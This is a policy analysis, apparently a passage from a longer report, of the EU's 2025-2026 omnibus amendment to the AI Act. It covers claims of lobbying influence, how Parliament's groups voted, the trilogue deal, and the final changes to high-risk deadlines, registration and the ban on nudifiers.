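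Uncertainty was a separate problem for companies, whether or not they had prepared. Kid Parchariyanon of the investment firm SeaX Ventures said in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency* that start-ups "need clarity more than leniency", because shifting timelines slow hiring and partnerships. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* similarly found that companies faced "more uncertainty than clarity". Much of this uncertainty came from the trigger and the tight legislative timetable, and a fixed delay adopted quickly would have avoided most of it. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks were pleased with the extra time once the dates were nearly settled.

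### Did the Commission copy Big Tech's requests?

The main evidence comes from *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying. It covers both omnibus bills. For each of eight proposed changes, it sets the Commission's text, or a summary of it, beside quotations from lobbying papers, many of them submissions to the Commission's consultation.

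The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight as close matches with Big Tech's positions. On the eighth, automated decisions under the GDPR, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl thought that insurers' lobbying had mainly been decisive. The Good Lobby wrote that it "looks very much like the tech industry did the drafting". The original analysis does not go quite that far, but it claims influence as well as resemblance, saying that the Commission "appears to be bowing to this lobbying pressure" and that the campaign to delay the AI Act "has clearly paid off".

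Five of the eight changes are in the data omnibus. The three in the AI bill are the delay, the end of registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and the wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks. The table also lists some requests that did not succeed. DOT Europe and ITI are associations whose members include large technology companies.

| Request | Who made it | What the AI bill did |
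|---|---|---|
| No registration for systems judged not to be high-risk | DOT Europe | Granted |
| No registration for any system | DIGITALEUROPE | Kept it for high-risk systems |
| High-risk duties at least 12 months after the standards | DIGITALEUROPE | 6 months for Annex III, 12 for Annex I, with end dates even if standards are late |
| A pause for the Act as a whole | Meta | Delayed mainly the high-risk duties |
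| Sensitive data for bias checks in all AI systems and models | Google, ITI | Granted, with conditions |
| A higher compute threshold for "systemic risk" | CCIA Europe | No change |
| Different wording on copyright outside the EU | CCIA Europe | No change |

The bill matches industry's demands on registration and bias checks quite precisely. It follows the demand for a delay less closely, since it gave companies less time than they had asked for. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe the registration change as "completely in line" with what DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but DIGITALEUROPE had asked for much more. They also put the bias-check provision under the heading "Using your sensitive data to train AI", although it allows the use of such data only to detect and correct bias. The broader permission to train AI on personal data is in the other bill.

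The most telling industry request that the proposal refused was to raise the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. CCIA Europe called the threshold outdated, and raising it would have freed some models from the presumption. Only a few companies train models that large, so this was much closer to a pure Big Tech request than the request to delay the rules for hiring software, which many European companies also sell.

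#### Why a match isn't enough

The standards were late, and anyone who had to follow them could see that. Poland and Czechia raised the idea of a delay in June 2025, and Airbus and Mercedes-Benz asked for one in July. The German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2025), found several of its long-standing demands in the bill, including later high-risk duties and less registration. European AI Forum said the same in nearly identical words. This overlap alone does not show that European AI companies wrote the proposal, since they and the Commission may have been responding to the same late standards.

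The two groups chose their examples by starting from the Commission's changes and looking for lobbyists who had wanted them. Almost any amendment will match some request, because dozens of associations submitted long wish lists. A fairer test would start from the complete wish lists and count how many requests succeeded, for Big Tech and for everyone else. The refusals in the table suggest that Big Tech's success rate would be well below seven out of eight, although a handful of examples can't give a reliable rate either.

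The same problem arises with the final law. It sets fixed dates, which CCIA Europe had asked for. But BEUC, on the other side of the argument, had also asked that any extension be unconditional and limited in time, and the member states disliked the trigger too.

Lobbying may still have affected when the Commission changed its mind and how far it went, even if late standards gave it a genuine reason. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, and companies presumably expect that spending to have some effect. Big Tech's demands are also hard to separate from those of European industry, because large American companies belong to DIGITALEUROPE too and can push for requests that it then makes to the Commission.

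Settling whether lobbying shaped the Commission's proposal would require internal drafts that changed after particular meetings, or officials willing to explain the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl count 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament in the current term, but members of Parliament do not write the Commission's proposals, so the count is relevant to Parliament's later treatment of the bill.

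Reyna's remark that the package was "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" is about who gains from the changes, rather than who asked for them. It does not fit the delay very well, because banks, hiring-software companies and medical device makers all got more time. The Jacques Delors Centre argued more carefully that looser rules may strengthen foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate, even if European companies asked for the changes.

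### Washington and the Draghi report

The US government had been pressing the EU since early 2025. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February. In August, as Euronews reported, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies.

On 7 November, twelve days before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission planned to pause parts of the Act under intense pressure from large technology companies and Washington. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) repeats the story, which Reuters could not immediately verify. It quotes an unnamed senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about changes to the AI Act and other digital laws.

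This is better evidence of influence than the matching texts, because an official acknowledged the talks. But "engaging" may mean anything from listening politely to negotiating the wording, and the remark doesn't show what the Americans asked for or got. The bill does little to clarify this, since it postponed duties that apply to both American and European sellers of hiring software but left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

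The European Commission's questions and answers on the package say the measures reflect the recommendations of a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. *Thrown under the omnibus*, an analysis by the foreign-policy think tank ECFR, says Draghi identified red tape and fragmented regulation as key reasons the EU was becoming less competitive than the US. Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told Parliament in September 2025 that the omnibus should "help EU companies". The proposal also cites the Commission's consultations, as the Council of the EU paper shows.

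The dates support part of this account. Draghi's report appeared four months before Trump returned to office, so the general push for simpler rules did not start in Washington. But the report came out only a month after the AI Act entered into force, when none of the high-risk duties applied. It could not show that these rules were failing or that sixteen months was the right delay, although it could justify a wish for less regulation. Draghi himself called for a pause a year later, in September 2025, when American pressure was well under way.

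Both explanations may be true. European executives and the US government wanted much the same thing in the summer of 2025, which made it easy for the Commission to agree. Because their demands overlapped, it is hard for outsiders to tell which of them the Commission was agreeing with.

### What the complaints are worth as evidence

Industry was still unhappy in May 2026, after Parliament and the member states had reached a deal. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe (2026) complained of "minimal improvements" and a "glaring gap" between the talk of simplification and the result.

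The bill could still be deregulation even though industry found it timid, because lobby groups judge a bill against what they asked for, while deregulation is measured against the old law. An executive who asks for a two-year delay and gets sixteen months may be disappointed, but a job applicant still goes sixteen months without the right to an explanation. Lobby groups also have good reason to sound dissatisfied during negotiations, since appearing satisfied would weaken their case for further concessions.

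Industry's praise does not prove that the delay is deregulation. A company may welcome a delay because it hopes to avoid the rules, or because it wants to see the standards before it spends money on complying.

The Commission kept registration for high-risk systems, the fundamental rights assessment and the threshold for systemic risk, each of which at least one industry group wanted to remove or relax. That sets some limit on how deregulatory the bill was. The complaints about the trigger for the rules' start date count against calling the bill simplification, because rules with no certain start date are harder to prepare for.

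## How did members of the European Parliament divide as they took up the proposal?

In November 2025, the European Parliament's political groups from the centre to the left attacked the Commission's plans. On 26 March 2026, Parliament approved its own version of the AI bill by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Members had rewritten much of the bill by then but kept the full delay. Much of what had angered the centre and left groups in November was in the data omnibus, which was not part of the vote.

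### The groups' first reactions

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament with 188 members at the time, welcomed the package the day it was published and wanted Parliament and the Council to adopt it quickly. EPP member Eva Maydell complained in the group's *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025) that money spent "ticking a box" was lost to innovation.

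Other groups had reacted a week earlier to a leaked draft. The Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, sent the Commission an open letter warning of "potential risks". Five members of the liberal group Renew Europe, including its chair, Valérie Hayer, asked the Commission to withdraw anything that went against fundamental rights and privacy. Stieffatre writes in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan* that the changes to the GDPR alarmed Renew most. On AI, its members asked only that the Commission not weaken its ambitions for controlling the riskiest systems.

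The Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Greens and regional parties, criticised both bills and said the AI changes would "reduce" obligations for risky systems. On 18 November Greens/EFA (2025) proposed an independent Digital Enforcement Agency to give companies clearer guidance without reopening the laws. Leïla Chaibi of The Left, Parliament's furthest-left group, was preparing a written question about the influence of American technology lobbies. About thirty members of The Left, the Greens and S&D planned to sign it.

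In a resolution of 11 September 2025, Parliament as a whole had also urged the Commission to prepare an impact assessment for every legislative proposal and insisted that simplification must not weaken digital rights or consumer protection, as Niestadt notes. The Commission did not prepare an assessment for the AI bill, and Parliament went ahead without one.

### Two rapporteurs and a promise not to hurry

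Committees first discussed the package on 3 December. Renate Nikolay of the Commission's technology department appeared before the internal market committee (IMCO), and Virkkunen before the industry committee. Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’* predicted that the debate would be "long, difficult and potentially explosive", but Parliament settled its position on the AI bill only sixteen weeks later.

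IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) shared the lead on the bill, and each named a co-rapporteur in January. IMCO chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and LIBE chose Michael McNamara, an independent Irish member who sits with Renew. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) notes that McNamara already co-chaired Parliament's working group on the AI Act's implementation, and that Kokalari had worked on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

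The Commission had hoped for a quick procedure, but according to Szczepanski's *AI Act Omnibus* (2026), McNamara said he would not act hastily. He had some leverage because the Commission needed the law before August and could not get it without Parliament, though the deadline also limited Parliament.

### The hearing of 26 January

The civil liberties committee questioned Commission officials on Monday, 26 January. heise online reported that almost all the groups criticised the proposals and that there was talk of a "deregulation initiative". The hearing covered both omnibus bills, so the phrase does not describe the AI bill alone.

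McNamara found it astonishing that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article". His phrase matches the title of the lobbying analysis that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published that month. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that McNamara also asked how far the companies' demands had influenced the governments that wanted a delay, although those governments usually cited a lack of resources for enforcement.

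Nikolay replied that the changes followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses. She also cited the Draghi report. This does not rule out American influence, since American demands overlapped with those of European businesses.

McNamara also asked whether EU rules would now stand only until "powerful lobby groups" or powerful countries outside the EU questioned what the rules did for them. This worry doesn't depend on who drafted the bill. If companies see that lawmakers will reopen a law before its main duties start, they have a reason to lobby against the next law instead of preparing for it. But lawmakers do sometimes set dates that turn out to be unrealistic, and correcting one doesn't necessarily show a lack of resolve.

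Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member of S&D, said the AI Act had taken years to negotiate. He wanted the Commission to produce "a record of which kind of thinking" had led it to revise laws "that have not actually entered into force". He argued that internal documents could show that the idea had come from within the Commission and not from outside pressure.

His wording was imprecise, because the AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and its bans already applied. But his point was sound for the high-risk rules. Nobody had yet had to follow them, so the Commission had no evidence of how they worked in practice. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, makes a similar objection.

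Nikolay had helped negotiate the GDPR, and said its history showed what happens when countries apply a law differently and businesses lack legal certainty. She said that with the standards missing, "we can be blind to that" or fix the problem now. Her argument is a good defense of the delay, which lawmakers had to agree on before the deadline or not at all. It does less to explain why the same bill ended the AI literacy duty, which had applied for nearly a year and did not depend on standards. In Andrews' account, Nikolay did not address the request for a record.

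Birgit Sippel, a German member of S&D, criticised letting AI companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The original Act already allowed this, but the bill would have removed the public register entry that lets outsiders see the decision. Her criticism was therefore a reason to keep registration.

Axel Voss, a German EPP member who had worked on the original Act, urged his colleagues not to let the Act's timetable rush them. He doubted whether the drafts would combine the GDPR and the AI Act in a way that gave companies legal certainty. His group had called for swift adoption in November, so members who were impatient with the AI Act were not always confident in the Commission's text.

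### Remarks that concerned the other bill

Green and Social Democrat members spent much of the hearing on a new definition of personal data, which is unrelated to the dates for high-risk AI. Under the data omnibus, a company could more freely share pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, if the recipient could not identify the people.

Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of S&D and a rapporteur for the data omnibus, raised a question that is harder to assign to one side of the dispute. She asked why AI should get special permission to use sensitive data, as if it handled such data more safely than other software. She feared the end of the GDPR's "technological neutrality", the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses.

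Andrews connects Kaljurand's question with bias checks, which are in the AI bill. But Ana Gallego Torres, the Commission's director-general for justice and consumers, answered about training AI models and "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data. Both subjects belong to the data omnibus, though Kaljurand's objection could apply to the AI bill as well.

### More than 400 amendments

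In February the co-rapporteurs published a draft report, the first version of Parliament's position. They accepted the delay but replaced the Commission's trigger with fixed dates, December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I. Voss proposed the same dates, following wording the member states had circulated on 23 January.

Members of the two committees then tabled more than 400 amendments. The European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* is a short guide to them for makers of outdoor gear. Most of the amendments on timing also proposed fixed dates. The shortest postponement proposed for Annex III ended on 1 December 2026, four months after the original date, while two amendments would have postponed the rules for all high-risk systems to August 2028.

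One of those two copied, word for word, a text that the sporting goods federation FESI had circulated to members. FESI did not get its single date, but lobbyists' wording did reach Parliament's papers as well as, perhaps, the Commission's, and the lobbyists responsible need not represent technology giants.

Another amendment would have postponed only the duties that depend on technical standards and left the rest at August 2026. Employers would still have had to tell job applicants about high-risk tools from that date. This was close to what BEUC and the data protection authorities wanted, and it fitted the Commission's reason for the delay better than the Commission's bill did. The committees did not adopt it. The only provision they exempted from the delay was Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish its overdue guidelines on what counts as high-risk.

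Members also disagreed about registration. Some wanted to keep it in full, while others wanted to go further than the Commission and also free providers from having to write down why they considered a system not to be high-risk.

By mid-February, according to Szczepanski, there was also widespread resistance to the powers the bill gave the Commission, which some saw as a "power grab". The Commission would decide when the rules started, and its AI Office would supervise more companies. Fixed start dates appealed to industry, which wanted certainty, and to members who didn't trust the Commission to decide the timing. By 5 March, Table.Media reported, most of the negotiators for the other groups, known as shadow rapporteurs, supported delaying the rules.

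### What Parliament changed

The two committees adopted their joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament (2026) published the report with the Commission's wording and the members' amendments side by side.

| Subject | Commission's bill | Parliament's position |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | After a Commission decision, with latest dates | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
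| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy |
| Systems judged not to be high-risk | No registration | Registration with a shorter entry |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | If "necessary" | If "strictly necessary" |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 |
| Nudifiers | Nothing | A ban |
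| AI in machinery, toys, medical devices and similar products | AI Act applies directly | Requirements apply through the product laws |

#### Fixed dates

The fixed dates gave companies certainty but did not shorten the delay, because they are the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Members worried about unprotected job applicants gained only the assurance that the wait would end. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026 and the Commission had taken its decision on 1 January 2027, the duties for hiring tools would have started on 1 July 2027 under the Commission's bill. Under Parliament's version they start five months later, however early the standards arrive.

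#### AI literacy and registration

Parliament restored the AI literacy duty in a weaker form. The original Act required companies to "ensure" a sufficient level of knowledge, but Parliament wanted them to "support" it. An employer that offers a decent course would probably comply even if half its staff learn little from it. Parliament also tasked the Commission with issuing guidance on the duty, which addresses the complaint that nobody knew what it required. This compromise is reasonable and closer to simplification than the Commission's proposal, because the duty remains and becomes easier to follow.

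On registration, the committees kept the database entry but deleted the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. A parent could still look up the exam-marking tool and see which exemption its maker relies on, but not why the maker thinks it applies. A regulator could find the tool and then ask for the full assessment. This preserves most of what the data protection authorities wanted to protect. The deletion saves companies almost no work, since they have to write down their reasons anyway.

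#### Products with their own safety laws

Parliament went further than the Commission in loosening the Act's rules for products. It moved every law listed in Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* says that obligations under the Act "can be less stringent" for these products.

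Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member who negotiated for the Greens in IMCO, blamed the German Christian Democrats, who belong to the EPP. "Instead of one standard for high risk AI, EPP now wants twelve," she said in Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU*. She called this an exemption from the AI Act, which slightly overstates it, because for medical devices, radio equipment and several other products, the amendments would write the Act's core requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, into the product law. They would also bar the Commission from going beyond those requirements when it adds detail.

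That closes part of the gap that the testing organisations had warned about. But the passages that carry over the requirements for the system itself leave out the separate section on what providers and deployers must do. In a comparison summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, Marcel Mir Teijeiro and Koen Holtman of the AI Standards Lab preferred the Council's version, which kept these products under the Act. They favoured Parliament's version on other points, such as a legal guarantee of resources for the AI Office.

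A new recital would also have narrowed what counts as a safety function, which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Features that only add convenience or improve performance would not have counted, as long as their failure could not directly endanger anyone. Kokalari said Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". Her argument is persuasive for a product like a washing machine that picks its own programme.

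Emptying Section A also removed the purpose of one of the clearest simplifications in the Commission's bill, the single application for testing bodies. The committees deleted the recital explaining it.

### Grok and the ban on nudifiers

The Commission's bill to amend the AI Act contained nothing on sexual deepfakes. Then, at the start of January 2026, users of X found that changes to its chatbot Grok let them create and share sexualised images of real adults and children. This caused worldwide outrage, according to RTÉ's *MEPs back proposed ban on 'nudification' apps*. Parliament held a debate on 20 January, at which Virkkunen spoke. It was then about to appoint the members who would handle the bill.

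The Greens proposed adding nudifiers to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and the committees agreed. Under Parliament's version, nobody could sell or use an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban would not apply to systems with effective safety measures against such images.

The exception matters because many general image generators can produce nudity. An app sold for making fake nude images of classmates would be illegal, but a general generator could stay on the market if its provider took effective measures to prevent such images and acted against repeated misuse after release. Parliament did not define "effective", so a regulator would have to judge how many failures to allow before a provider's measures no longer qualify.

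The ban had wide support. The member states had included similar bans in their own position on 13 March, five days before the committees voted, and McNamara called the ban something "our citizens expect of the co-legislators". Van Sparrentak, however, said the Greens "had to push hard against Conservatives".

The ban complicated the dispute over deregulation because it was itself new regulation and gave critics of the bill a good reason to vote for it. It did not help rejected job applicants, whose rights the same bill postponed.

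### How each group voted in committee

The committees' European Parliament report lists every vote by name. Counted by group, the result was:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Renew Europe | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Patriots for Europe | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 8 | 0 | 3 |
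| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only The Left opposed the text as a group. Chaibi voted against it. López Aguilar, Kaljurand and Voss voted for it. Sippel and two other S&D members, Katarina Barley and Cecilia Strada, abstained.

The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), to the right of the EPP, supported the text but thought it did not go far enough. Their negotiator Piotr Müller called it "a step forward, but only a partial one" in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. He wanted Parliament to remove obligations that companies could not meet in practice and leave more room for research.

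Müller also complained that the committees had rejected an ECR amendment requiring the Commission to keep clear records of its contacts with large AI providers. The adopted text includes a recital under which the AI Office should keep organised records of its communications with the companies behind the most powerful models, but recitals aren't binding, so his complaint is still partly valid. López Aguilar, from the other side of the chamber, had asked for something similar in January.

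Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, the two groups furthest to the right, voted unanimously for the text. They later said that the simplification did not go far enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. By then Renew held the same view, which was very different from the one in the letter its leaders had sent in November, although that letter was mainly about privacy.

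Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had argued that the far right was helping Big Tech in its campaign. The committee vote can't confirm this, because nearly all the other members voted the same way.

### From criticism in January to 569 votes in March

Parliament voted in plenary on 26 March without a debate and with few further amendments, as Szczepanski had reported three days earlier. Members largely confirmed the committees' text, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026).

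Part of the explanation is that the January hearing dealt with the whole package, and the changes to personal data rules drew much of the anger. By March, Parliament had split the work, so a member could vote for the AI bill while still planning to fight the data omnibus.

The deadline also put pressure on members to agree on a position. Without one, Parliament could not negotiate, and the high-risk duties would start on 2 August without finished standards and, in many countries, without an authority to enforce them. Some members may have preferred that to a sixteen-month delay, but most amendments on timing had asked for fixed dates in place of the trigger, which still meant a delay.

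Parliament's changes then gave nearly every side something. The left and the Greens got the nudifier ban, registration and a shorter grace period for marking AI-generated content. The EPP got what it wanted on product laws, and industry and governments got fixed dates. McNamara welcomed a compromise that most members, and "at least the centrist parties", could accept.

The critics also had little prospect of a better text if they refused to compromise. The EPP and the three groups to its right cast 60 of the 118 votes in committee, enough to pass a version without S&D, Renew or the Greens if they all voted together. Whether the EPP would have tried this is unknown, and its allies were unreliable, since three ECR members abstained even on the compromise. Still, the possibility gave the centre-left good reason to settle.

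The March vote set Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states, including its additions to the proposal. It did not adopt the law, and members could still reject the negotiated text. In June, 423 members voted for the final text and 174 abstained.

*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) shows that the committees and the Council already agreed on fixed dates, simplified registration and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. A quick deal looked possible, and the first meeting with the Council was due on the day of the plenary vote.

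### Changed minds or a changed text?

The Greens changed the text but still considered the proposal deregulation. On the day of the plenary vote, Greens/EFA called the Commission's proposals "an attempt at de-regulation under the pretext of cutting red tape". In June, van Sparrentak said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* that her group had turned an attempt to weaken AI rules into a "Green win". The Left did not change its mind either, and after the June vote both groups argued that there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

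S&D's position is harder to interpret. Most of its members voted for the text, including two of the Commission's sharpest questioners in January, but their votes don't show their reasons. Their criticism had some effect, since the text kept the registration requirement and the strict test for sensitive data. Sippel's abstention best fits her January position, because companies would still classify their own systems and would now explain less publicly.

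McNamara's public position shifted the most. In January he had questioned whether the practical reasons for a delay were the real ones. He and Kokalari then called the bill "a welcome step" in the explanatory statement to their report, and said a postponement was necessary because the standards and guidelines were late, which was the Commission's argument. A joint statement with an EPP colleague is bound to be more polite than a question at a hearing, and he had won real changes. But nothing in the text addresses his worry about the precedent of postponing rules before they applied, which Parliament itself was now doing.

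The co-rapporteurs also had to declare whose input they had used. Their list includes Google Ireland, Microsoft, IBM and the industry association DOT Europe, as well as EDRi, Access Now and Save the Children. The list doesn't show what each organization asked for or got, but it is more than the Commission had offered López Aguilar.

Parliament's amendments to Article 111 shorten the grace period for marking AI-generated content but leave the grandfathering clause for high-risk systems unchanged. The best argument for calling the delay deregulation rests on that clause, but it does not appear to have featured in the January hearing. Under the position that 569 members supported, the hiring tool launched in November 2026 would still be exempt.

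## What did the final law change, and how did each side judge it?

The law that took effect on 27 July 2026 contains the full delay the Commission asked for. On most other points, Parliament and the member states moved the Commission's text back towards the original Act. The main exception is machinery, where they loosened the Act further than the Commission's AI bill proposed.

### How the negotiations ended

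The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, about two weeks before Parliament. The two institutions already agreed on fixed dates and on a ban on nudifiers. Spain had pushed for the ban among the governments. In comments the Council collected in early March, Slovenia backed Spain but warned against duplicating existing EU law.

The second trilogue, on 28 April, ended without a deal after about twelve hours. (Agence Europe dates it to 28 March, but that was a Saturday, two days after Parliament had agreed its position. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), from 29 April, has the talks collapsing on Tuesday, which was the 28th.)

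The negotiators disagreed over product laws, according to Conventus Law. Parliament wanted to move all the laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly. Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary were among the countries opposed, according to Agence Europe. Germany suggested moving only industrial products. Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, said his country was "in favour of simplification, but not deregulation", much as he had said a year earlier.

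The failure left companies uncertain about the August deadline, which was three months away. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* said it was "complicated" whether they should stop counting on an extension.

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal early the next morning, after nine hours. The deal was close to the German suggestion, with machinery moving to Section B and everything else staying in Section A. AI Law Wiki's *News-EU-AI-Act-Omnibus-Deal-May-2026* (2026), which relies on press reports, credits lobbying by Germany, Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and says that Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for the change personally. For the products that stayed, the deal lets the Commission switch off overlapping duties later.

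The deal then needed only formal approval. Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, and the full Parliament followed on 16 June. The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows.

### Why the majority shrank in June

Support in Parliament fell from 569 votes in March to 423 in June, although 17 more members took part. Votes against rose only from 45 to 57, while abstentions jumped from 23 to 174.

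Most of the abstentions came from the right. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 62 were from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and 51 from Patriots for Europe. Many of them had probably voted for the text in March, when only 68 members opposed it or abstained. The Left group cast 31 of the 57 votes against.

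The Patriots had tabled a motion to reject the deal. Pisonero Hernàndez reports in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* that the ECR wanted to state explicitly that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before an AI system goes on the market, and to tie the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. The trilogues had also just removed most of Parliament's product exemptions, which may explain why both groups could support the March text but not the June one.

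Some members in the centre dissented too. Szczepanski reports that most French members of Renew and of the Socialists withheld their support. Renew as a group had said in May that it was pleased but would have liked more simplification.

Most of the members who left the majority belonged to groups that thought the law deregulated too little, so the smaller majority does not mean that members were coming to see the law as deregulation.

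### What happened to each proposal

The last column of this table follows the text that the European Union published in its Official Journal on 24 July.

| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
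| AI literacy | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems judged not to be high-risk | Registration | No registration | Registration with a shorter entry |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Providers of high-risk systems, if "strictly necessary" | Providers and deployers of any AI, if "necessary" | Providers and deployers of any AI, if "strictly necessary" |
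| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Small mid-caps | No special relief | Simplified documentation and lower maximum fines | Simplified documentation, and lower maximum fines except for banned practices |
| AI Office | Supervises some systems built on the same company's model | Sole supervisor of those systems and of AI in very large platforms | Sole supervisor, with more exceptions and detailed powers |

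Parliament's weaker version of the AI literacy duty became law. Companies do not have to guarantee that any individual employee reaches a particular level of AI literacy, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

**Registration.** Here too Parliament's version became law, with its shorter database entry.

The data protection authorities had asked for two limits on the wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks, and the final law includes both. It restores the requirement that the use be strictly necessary. Companies other than high-risk providers may also use such data only against bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The permission still takes effect before the duty to look for bias. The recitals justify this as a way to let providers prepare, which makes sense only for companies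 that intend to comply.

**Marking.** Systems already on sale got a grace period of four months. AI Law Wiki gives three, but that was Parliament's opening position.

The final law sets out the AI Office's enforcement powers in four new articles instead of leaving them to a later act. The Office can demand information, enter and seal business premises, order access to an AI system, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. For some failures to cooperate, it can also impose a daily penalty until the company complies. When a national authority asks it to look into a case, the Office has four months to say whether it will act, and it must give reasons if it won't.

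If an AI system under the Office's supervision needs an outside check before sale, the Commission must now assign that check to an independent assessment body. The Commission's own bill would have allowed it to do the check itself. National authorities continue to supervise AI in critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by banks, police and border agencies.

The law provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but sets no figure. Two smaller requests failed. The sentence placing the EU institutions' own AI outside the Office's authority is still only in a recital, and the final text drops the recital Parliament's committees had wanted on keeping records of contacts with the companies behind the most powerful models.

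One late change is simplification by almost anyone's definition. A bank that has to assess how its credit-scoring system affects fundamental rights can now reuse the relevant parts of its existing data protection assessment, though it still has to do both assessments.

### The ban on nudifiers

The legislators added two bans to the Act, both applying from 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

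A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photographs. The provider of a general image generator also breaks it if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. A person or company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material. Using a badly protected generator to make a birthday card, for example, does not break the ban.

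Parliament's March text had not specified how good the safeguards must be. Under the recitals, they are now adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, though "sufficiently" is still open to dispute. The provider must also correct misuse that it sees or hears about.

### A narrower "safety component"

Under Annex I, an AI system counts as high-risk only if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment under the safety law that covers it. The original Act defined a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was.

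Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation, better performance or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

In a lift, for example, software that detects a hand between the closing doors is a safety component. Software that learns where to park the cabin in the mornings is not, because it is a convenience. Software that adjusts the motor to save electricity is harder to classify because its purpose is efficiency, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could make the cabin drop or stop dangerously.

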